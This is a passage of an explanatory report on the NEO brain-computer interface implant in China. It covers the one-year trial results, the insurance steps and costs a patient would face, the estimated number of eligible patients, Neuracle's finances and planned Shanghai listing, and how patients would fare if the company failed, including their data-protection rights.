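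Neuracle has listed NEO on the purchasing platforms of 27 of the 31 mainland provinces. Hospitals there can buy the device at the listed price, but each must still decide whether to stock it. A hospital also needs surgeons who can place the strips, therapists who can supervise months of training, and engineers who can tune the decoder. 虎嗅网 expects the need for these teams to limit NEO's spread at least as much as manufacturing does, and Fudan University says wider use depends on standardised training and better payment arrangements.

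There appear to be no published test scores or complication figures for the commercial patients as a group, which is not surprising after less than five months. Their results will be a useful test of how well NEO works outside a trial, because the approval covers some people whom the trial excluded.

### One-year results from the trial

The best new evidence about what a buyer can expect comes from the 32 trial participants, who have now had their implants for at least a year. Neuracle's updated share prospectus, which 周 summarises, gives a 100% response rate with the glove at 3, 6 and 12 months. According to 虎嗅网, the trial protocol set the threshold for a response, so the company did not choose it after seeing the scores.

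The prospectus also gives the number of participants who improved with their bare hands, which the results announced in December 2025 left out.

| Time since surgery | Participants whose bare-hand score had improved | Share of the 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20 | 62.5% |
| 6 months | 22 | 68.8% |
| 12 months | 26 | 81.3% |

At three and six months, "improved" means a gain of at least 6 points on ARAT in one arm. The 12-month figure presumably uses the same threshold, though 周 describes it only as a significant improvement.

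A candidate willing to train as hard as the participants did could reasonably hope to be among the four in five who improve. With only 32 participants, the true share could be between about 65% and 91%. Six had not reached the threshold after a year, and without a comparison group, practice alone may explain some of the others' gains.

The steady results with the glove suggest that the electrodes and decoder still worked well enough in every participant after a year, which the first patient's recordings alone could not show.

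### A code is not coverage

NEO has completed only the first three of the four steps required before a Chinese patient can get any money back for an implant. Reports that it has entered the insurance system are correct but can easily mislead. For example, the full headline of Bradley's *China Just Beat Neuralink With A Commercial Brain Chip* (2026) suggests that health insurance can cover the implant.

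| Step | What it does | NEO's position |
|---|---|---|
| National price category | Names a service that hospitals may charge for | In place since March 2025 |
| Provincial fee | Sets the charge for the surgeon's work | Set province by province, starting with Hubei |
| Insurance code | Identifies the product in billing and settlement systems | Issued two days after approval |
| Reimbursement | Pays part of the patient's bill | None from basic insurance for the device |

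The National Healthcare Security Administration, which runs China's public insurance, created three price categories for brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) a year before NEO's approval. They cover implanting an invasive BCI, removing one, and fitting a non-invasive one. Without the removal category, a hospital would have no standard way to charge for taking out a failed device.

Provinces then set the fees for the procedure, and hospitals charge for the device separately. Hubei, the first province to set fees, chose 6,552 yuan for implantation and 3,139 yuan for removal. The implantation fee is less than 1.5% of NEO's list price, so even free surgery would make little difference to the total.

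周, citing Beijing Daily, reports that Shanghai added NEO to its medical insurance list of consumables on 23 March, ten days after the approval. But about six months later, Neuracle told the stock exchange that neither the national nor any local basic insurance catalogue covered it. Both statements can be true if Shanghai's list includes products that hospitals may bill through the insurance system but patients must pay for themselves. Neuracle's statement is the better evidence on reimbursement because it is more recent and the company had good reason to mention any public coverage.

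Huashan's price filing of 28 April allowed the hospital to charge for the treatment but did not oblige any insurer to pay for it. According to Yicai, Shanghai's insurance bureau is still collecting data from hospitals and patients and working on its payment policy.

### Shanghai's commercial policy

The only insurance known to pay towards NEO is Hu Hui Bao (沪惠保), a low-cost commercial policy that Shanghai residents can buy on top of their basic insurance. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) also describes NEO's cover as commercial. In June, 虎嗅网 reported that the policy pays up to 150,000 yuan for materials that are used in inpatient BCI surgery and not covered by basic insurance. It was then the only policy of its kind to do so.

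A month later, it was still unclear what deductible the policy has and what share of costs it pays. Neither is likely to matter much to patients, because NEO costs 475,000 yuan and the policy's limit is 150,000. Without a deductible, a policy that paid 32% of the price would reach that limit. Policies like this often pay a lower percentage for conditions that existed before the customer bought cover, and everyone eligible for NEO has such a condition. Even at 50%, however, the patient would get the full 150,000 yuan.

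The policy is tied to Shanghai's basic insurance, so a patient insured in Sichuan would normally get nothing from it, even if they travelled to Huashan for the operation.

### What a patient would pay

Estimates of 300,000 to 500,000 yuan for the whole treatment have circulated, but they do not appear to be based on a published price. 虎嗅网 still described NEO's price as undisclosed in June and July. NEO's list price is now higher than the lower part of that range, so a total that low would be possible only if hospitals obtained large discounts. At the list price, a total of 500,000 yuan would leave only 25,000 yuan for everything else.

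A rough calculation assumes that scans, anaesthesia, surgery and the hospital stay cost 30,000 yuan, which brings the total bill to 505,000 yuan. It also assumes that basic insurance pays 70% of this hospital cost and none of the device cost.

| Situation | Patient's share of the device | Patient's share of hospital costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic insurance only | 475,000 yuan | 9,000 yuan | 484,000 yuan |
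| Basic insurance and the full Hu Hui Bao payment | 325,000 yuan | 9,000 yuan | 334,000 yuan |
| Hypothetical: basic insurance also pays 70% of the device | 142,500 yuan | 9,000 yuan | 151,500 yuan |

Average disposable income in China was about 41,000 yuan per person in 2024. A patient with the Shanghai policy would pay about eight years' income, and one without it nearly twelve. Doubling the assumed hospital costs would add only 9,000 yuan to each total.

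The figures leave out costs and savings after discharge. Patients train for hours a day over many months, and those who live far from the hospital may need accommodation nearby. Family members often stop work to help. But someone who can eat and drink without help may need less paid care, which could offset part of the cost over several years. An insurer deciding whether to cover NEO would want to measure that saving, but the trial results published so far do not include it.

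Public insurance could also lower the price itself. The Chinese government has negotiated very large discounts on drugs and common implants such as coronary stents by offering manufacturers high volumes. That method would be hard to use for NEO while sales are in the dozens and no competing product is on the market.

### How many people could use it?

The approval's conditions exclude most of the estimated 3.7 million people in China with spinal cord injuries, but there is no official count of those who qualify. The table applies each condition in turn to estimate that number. The percentages are assumptions chosen to give a plausible range, and the last is the least certain.

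| Condition | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury is in the neck | 45% | 55% | 65% |
| Grade A, B or C, the more severe grades | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Aged 18 to 60 now | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Can move an arm but cannot grip | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| People who qualify | About 67,000 | About 244,000 | About 505,000 |

虎嗅网 reports that more than 70% of patients were under 50 when injured. The share who are now 60 or younger is probably lower than this suggests, because people live with these injuries for decades and age out of the approved range.

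Under the middle assumptions, about 6.6% of people with a spinal cord injury would qualify. That includes about 6,000 of the 90,000 people newly injured each year, once their condition has been stable for long enough.

Far fewer will have the operation, because some will be unfit for surgery and others will not want a brain implant that only helps them grip. If one in a hundred of the middle group were willing and able to pay, Neuracle would have about 2,400 customers in total, many times its current orders. For the next few years, price and hospital capacity are therefore likely to limit sales more than the number of eligible patients does.

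Larger estimates of the market usually include other illnesses. The headline of 虎嗅网's June article refers to 30 million patients, most of whom have had strokes. Neuracle's prospectus gives a figure of 28.5 million stroke patients for 2025 and presents them as a future market, but NEO is not approved for them.

### A loss-making company with another business

Neuracle earned all its revenue up to June 2026 from products used outside the head. Two Tsinghua graduates, Xu Honglai and Huang Xiaoshan, founded the company in 2011, and it began work on implants only in 2019. Its main product is equipment that records brain signals from the scalp. Hospitals and researchers pay an average of 159,100 yuan a unit, a third of NEO's list price.

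| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Net loss (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 75.2 | 48.8 |
| 2024 | 66.0 | 49.5 |
| 2025 | 108.5 | 230 |
| First half of 2026 | 46.3 | 65.5 |

Neuracle's 2025 loss was inflated by shares it gave its two founders. The company valued the shares at 192 million yuan and recorded the whole amount as an expense that year. Without this and other one-off items, the loss was 47.3 million yuan, down from 58.1 million in 2024. The loss in the first half of 2026 is more worrying because it exceeded the underlying loss for all of 2025. The company spent 54% of its revenue on selling its products, compared with an average of 20% at similar companies. Neuracle attributes this to building a national sales network while its sales are still small.

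Neuracle would have to sell NEO much faster to close the gap. If it received the full list price and made the same 78% gross margin as on its 2025 sales, each set would contribute about 370,000 yuan. It would then need to sell about 130 sets a year to cover its underlying 2025 loss, but surgeons are currently implanting fewer than 40 a year. The actual number needed is probably higher, because distributors and taxes take part of the price and a larger business costs more to run.

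### The Shanghai listing

Neuracle hopes to raise 2.5 billion yuan by listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. It plans to issue up to 20 million shares, at least a quarter of the total, according to 财联社's *冲刺“脑机接口第一股”，博睿康科创板ipo拟融资25亿元* (2026). If it raised the full amount by selling exactly a quarter of its shares, the company would be worth 10 billion yuan, about 92 times its 2025 revenue, and investors would be paying almost entirely for what implants might earn later.

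The exchange accepted Neuracle's listing application on 11 June and then asked about NEO's sales, demand and potential market. Neuracle updated its prospectus on 29 September. 王 (2026), in *云深处、博睿康等企业回复问询*, lists it among the companies that answered such questions between 28 September and 4 October. This reply to the first round of questions is the latest step reported. Neuracle still needs clearance from the exchange and registration with the national securities regulator before it can sell shares.

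In its updated prospectus, Neuracle raised the budget for BCI research from 1.54 billion yuan to 1.78 billion and cut the budget for production from 410 million to 174 million. Another 550 million would go towards running costs. The smaller production budget suggests that the company does not expect factory capacity to limit sales soon.

Neuracle can list without making a profit, but the exchange will remove it if it has both a net loss and revenue below 100 million yuan in its fourth full year after listing, or if its net assets are negative. Its 2025 revenue was just above the revenue threshold. The fourth full year would be 2030 if it listed by the end of 2026, and 2031 if it listed in 2027.

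### Public and private money

The wider industry has had little difficulty raising money. Liu Qiyu (2026) reports in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* that 43 Chinese BCI companies raised 9.37 billion yuan in 104 funding rounds between 2013 and May 2026. They raised more in the first four months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Neuracle's planned listing would raise over a quarter as much as the sector did over the full 13 years.

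The state is a growing source of funding for BCIs. China launched a national venture capital fund in December 2025 with a 20-year life, much longer than most private funds, and it has reached preliminary agreements to invest in BCIs and other strategic industries. In February 2026, Beijing announced an 8-billion-yuan fund with 1 billion set aside for BCIs and other "future industries". Shanghai has about a third of China's BCI companies, and its development plan called for a semi-invasive BCI to reach clinical use there by 2027, a goal NEO met early.

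Long-term state money could help patients indirectly, since it makes a company less likely to close while people still depend on its implants. But funds usually invest in new products, and these announcements include no money set aside to support devices already in use.

### If the company fails

A person who buys NEO depends on Neuracle long after the operation. The casing is meant to last 20 years, but the outer coil, the relay and the glove will wear out, and the software needs occasional recalibration and security updates. A replacement coil and glove from another maker will not work with the implant unless that maker also has the software. Neuracle had net assets of 648 million yuan in June 2026, enough to cover about five years of losses at the rate of the first half of that year, though not all of those assets are cash.

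Official approval does not guarantee that patients will keep getting support for an implant. The American regulator approved the Argus II, made by the Californian company Second Sight, which gave some blind people a limited form of artificial vision. More than 350 people received one of the company's retinal implants. Second Sight stopped making the device in 2019 and dismissed most of its staff in 2020. In a 2022 investigation for IEEE Spectrum, Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris found that patients could no longer get repairs or replacement parts from the company. One man had a CT scan instead of the MRI scan his doctors wanted because he could not get the guidance they needed from Second Sight.

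The NEO implant has no battery, so it switches off when patients remove the outer coil, and they could leave it in place if it caused no trouble. Removing it would require another operation to unscrew the case from the skull and detach the strips from the dura. Tu found only limited data on removed BCI implants, so the risks of removal are hard to judge.

Chinese rules make the registered manufacturer responsible for a device's quality throughout its life, including recalls of faulty products. Hospitals must record the details of an implant in the patient's notes and keep their purchase records for implants permanently, so a later doctor should be able to find out which device a patient has. These duties are useful while the manufacturer exists, but there appears to be no rule that requires a BCI company to set aside money for repairs or removal in case it goes bankrupt, or to give its software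 to someone who could maintain it.

Neuracle could offer such protection by contract. It could deposit its software and technical drawings with an independent body that would release them if the company closed, and pay part of each sale into a fund for removing implants. A contribution of 10,000 yuan per patient would add about 2% to the price.

### Control of the recordings

NEO records while the patient uses it, and Neuracle's system builds up a personal database from the recordings that engineers use to adjust the decoder. The recordings could show how often someone uses the device. They could perhaps also show abnormal brain activity, since Neuracle is developing an epilepsy implant on the same platform to detect it. They cannot reveal what a person is thinking about, because they come from eight contacts over the hand area.

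China has no law specifically on brain data. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, treats medical information as sensitive, which should cover recordings linked to a named patient. A company may handle such data only for a specific and necessary purpose, and if it relies on the patient's consent, it must ask for it separately. Patients can request a copy of their data and withdraw their consent. If they withdraw it, Neuracle could have to delete recordings it has no other legal reason to keep, and a patient who withdraws completely might lose the help needed to tune the decoder.

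If another company takes over, the law also requires the seller to tell patients who will receive their data and how to contact the recipient. The new owner must get patients' consent again before using the data for a different purpose. These rules would give patients some control over the recordings, but they would not oblige the new owner to keep the implant working.

The law does not cover anonymous data, so Neuracle could use recordings without names to develop decoders for finer movements, provided nobody could trace the recordings to a person. That may be difficult to guarantee with only a few dozen patients, because each person's brain signals have a distinctive pattern. In February 2024, a national ethics committee issued guidelines for BCI research that call for protecting participants' privacy and obtaining informed consent, but they do not address what a company may do with data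 from paying customers.
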